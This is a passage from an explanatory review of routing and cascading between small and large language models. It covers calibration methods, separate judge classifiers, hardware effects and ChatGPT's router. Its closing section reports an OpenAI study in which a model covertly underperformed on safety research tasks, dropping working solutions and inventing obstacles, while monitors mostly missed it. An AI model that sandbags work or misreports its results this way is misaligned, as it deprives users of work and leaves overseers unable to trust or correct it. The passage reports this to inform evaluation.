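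The results for stated confidence may be out of date, since Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better at Khan Academy. On the other hand, the researchers left out queries for which a small model gave no readable confidence. A deployed router can't skip those queries and would have to escalate them or accept the small model's answers without a confidence score.

### Recalibrating for each workload

If thresholds don't transfer, an operator can refit the router for each workload. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) describes a method for this and tests it on search queries from a photo management system. The models had to extract up to six details, such as the camera and the lens, from queries that averaged six words.

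UCCI starts from a token-probability signal. At each position in the small model's answer, the software takes the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, p₁ − p₂. Over an answer of T tokens, the uncertainty is

u = 1 − (1/T) Σ (p₁ − p₂)

The software converts this number, u, into a probability of error using isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as u increases. If the small model was wrong on 5% of past queries with low values of u and 30% of those with higher values, the fitted function returns 0.05 for the first group and 0.30 for the second. The operator then runs both models on a separate set of labelled queries and picks the threshold that reaches the target accuracy at the lowest cost. The same procedure would work for stated confidence, although Kotte doesn't test it.

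Kotte proves that no other rule based on u can reach the target more cheaply, given three assumptions:

- The large model costs more than the small one.
- The large model is equally accurate whichever queries the router escalates.
- The map gives the true probability of error at each value of u.

Kotte acknowledges that the second assumption is the most likely to fail. It held well here, with the large model scoring an F1 of 0.928 on escalated queries and 0.932 overall. F1 combines the share of details a model finds with the share of its extractions that are right. The assumption failed badly for the pair of models that Pishehvar and colleagues tested, whose errors overlapped heavily.

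The third assumption requires labels. Kotte used 22,500 labelled queries to fit the map and another 15,000 to choose the threshold. Far fewer may be enough, but Kotte doesn't report results with smaller samples. In theory, the bound on calibration error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many. If the queries change over time, the operator has to fit the map again.

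UCCI reportedly reached a target F1 of 0.91 at 31% lower cost than using the large model alone. The small model (4 billion parameters) scored 0.847, and the large one (12 billion) scored 0.932 at 3.02 times the cost. Three problems make this result less impressive.

The cost formula counts only the large model's cost for an escalated query, although the small model has to answer first to produce u. The reported cost of 2.08 implies that the router escalated about 53% of queries. Counting both models raises the cost to 2.61 and cuts the saving to 13%. Sending a random 74% of queries straight to the large model and the rest to the small one would give roughly the same F1 at a cost of about 2.50, so at this price ratio the confidence signal doesn't save enough to cover the cost of obtaining it. If the large model cost ten times as much as the small one, the same routing decisions would save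 about 37%, compared with 23% for random routing.

The experiment also doesn't support Kotte's conclusion that the router is good because of calibration. The calibration map never falls as u rises, so it can create ties but can't otherwise change the order of the queries. Any threshold on the calibrated score therefore corresponds to a threshold on u. Conformal prediction, one of the methods Kotte compares with UCCI, used the same u without calibration and cost 2.18. The difference between that and UCCI's 2.08 must come from how each method chose its threshold.

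Kotte reports that ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.03, apparently on the queries used to fit the calibration map. But isotonic regression makes the average prediction equal the average outcome within every step of the map, so with the usual bins, ECE on those queries should be zero. It is therefore unclear what the 0.03 measures. Kotte tested only this one workload, so the study shows how to recalibrate a router but not how well the method works elsewhere.

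### Using a separate model to judge the answers

An operator can also train another model to judge the small model's answers, as FrugalGPT does, instead of relying on the small model's confidence. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues, 2026) combines this with routing queries before any model answers. Its system, CRE-Router, is designed for companies that run open-weight models on their own hardware.

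The software first groups queries with similar content. For each group it picks the model with the lowest value of

error + λ × cost

where λ sets how much accuracy the operator will give up to save money. Groups that small models usually get wrong go straight to a large one. For the rest, a small classifier reads the query, the answer and the answer's length, and estimates whether the answer is right. If the estimate is below 0.5, the query goes to the large model. Both stages learn from the same labels, which record whether each model answered each training question correctly.

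The table compares escalating the answers the classifier selects with escalating the same number at random. TeleMath and TeleQnA contain questions about telecommunications. The TeleMath figures include questions that were never candidates for escalation.

| Benchmark | No escalation | Random | Classifier | Every eligible answer escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleMath | 58.9% | 62.5% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
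| TeleQnA | 66.6% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 76.8% |
| AIME | 74.0% | 77.0% | 83.1% | 85.8% |

The AIME result is the most relevant to deployment, because the classifier was trained on competitions from 1983 to 2023 and tested on those from 2024 to 2026. It gained 9.1 of a possible 11.8 points, and the result for random escalation implies that it escalated only about a quarter of the answers. But escalating the longest answers first worked just as well, reaching 84.1%. On TeleMath, the advantage over random escalation was not statistically clear. The study doesn't include self-reported confidence, so it can't show whether a separate judge works better than self-reports.

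A separate judge's performance can also fail to carry over. Moslem and colleagues built their own version of FrugalGPT for TeleQnA and fitted it on 9,000 questions, on which the cascade appeared more accurate than the large model alone. On 1,000 new questions from the same benchmark, the cascade never exceeded 70.4%, while the large model scored 76.8%. The judges had seen the training answers, so they were much better at judging those than new ones. An operator who estimated accuracy from the training data would have deployed a cascade that was less accurate than the large model alone.

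### Changes in hardware and load

Processing time can change with the hardware, even for the same queries. Moslem and colleagues found that, with the same budget, their method chose different models for one graphics processor than for two on all three benchmarks. Adding the second processor cut the time per token by a factor of 1.0 (no change) to 1.7, depending on the model.

Load had a similar effect. With a single request on one processor, a smaller and a larger Gemma 4 model took about the same time per token. With 32 requests at once, the larger one took about twice as long. If the two models' answers are equally long, k, the small model's relative cost, falls from about 1 to about 0.5. With the same confidence scores, a cascade would lose money at quiet times and might save some at busy ones. An operator can correct for this by measuring each model's speed again, without new labels.

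A limit on time per token can still allow slow requests. With a limit of 25 milliseconds per token, CRE-Router matched its large model on TeleMath, 67.4% against 67.3%, and used 26% less time per token. But it chose models that wrote long reasoning traces, so the average request took 194 seconds. A single Gemma 4 model without reasoning scored 66.3% in 36 seconds. Moslem and colleagues recommend measuring time per request when some of the models reason at length.

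### Routers and agents in use

The best-known deployed router is the one OpenAI built into ChatGPT with GPT-5, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, it based the choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

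The router picks a model before any answer is generated, unlike a cascade, and its listed signals don't include a model's confidence in its own answer. The router's wide use is therefore not evidence that self-reported confidence works for routing.

OpenAI has since reduced the router's role. In December 2025 it stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reported that by March 2026 automatic switching had become an option under a "Configure" menu, and that many users had found the router opaque.

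OpenAI kept some automatic switching. With GPT-5.5, ChatGPT could still send a complex request to the reasoning model when a user had picked the fast "Instant" setting, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains. Companies with an Enterprise plan still had an "Auto Router", and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* describes a setting that lets administrators direct the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model. In September 2026, OpenAI moved towards manual choice for voice conversations by giving users the same controls over model and reasoning effort as in text chat (OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

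None of this shows how accurate the router was. A company might drop a good router because it sends too many queries to an expensive model, or keep a poor one because it saves money. Users can't judge the router's accuracy either, because they don't see what the other model would have written. Records of users switching models also miss some errors, since people switch when they notice a problem. They are least likely to notice confident, plausible mistakes, which a confidence threshold also lets through.

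To measure a router's errors, its builder has to take a random sample of the queries it kept on the cheap model, run the stronger model on them, and grade both answers. Unless those results are published, outsiders can't calculate s and f, the shares of wrong and right answers that the router escalates. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* reviews research routers with reported cost savings of about half to four fifths, and finds that none of those it compares has published enough pairs of cost and quality to draw the full trade-off. The reported savings also depend on the mix of queries, the price ratio and the quality the researchers required, so an operator can't expect the same savings on other traffic.

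Agents can also use their own judgement, instead of a threshold, to decide when to ask for help. Anthropic's advisor tool lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can stop to ask its user a question. Saxena and Upadhyay's experiments are a reason for caution, because the models tested used a helper only slightly more often on questions they would have got wrong than on questions they would have got right.

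How often a deployed agent asks for help doesn't show whether it asks at the right times. Suppose an agent asks in 20% of difficult tasks and 10% of easy ones. This suggests that it responds to difficulty, but it may still be asking in the difficult tasks it would have completed alone and not in those it fails. Checking this requires grading the runs in which it didn't ask.

### When a model leaves out a shortfall

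All of these methods assume that a model is trying to do the task and that any error in its report is a misjudgement. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a case where that assumption seems to fail. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this, and that staff had seen the model drop working solutions and make up obstacles.

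OpenAI gave models matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capability description. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. Astra's lower completion rate on tasks described as safety research was associated with its ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

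The comparison shows that a model's account of its work can omit a shortfall, leaving a router that relies on that account with no signal to escalate. The shortfall also depended on the task's stated purpose, so a threshold chosen on one kind of project could miss the shortfall on another of equal difficulty. The comparison measured completed work, not confidence scores, so it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would have stated a high probability of success.

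Adding a second model as a check may not be enough, since OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour. Grading the finished work under both descriptions revealed the gap, and an operator can run that test without relying on the model's self-reports.
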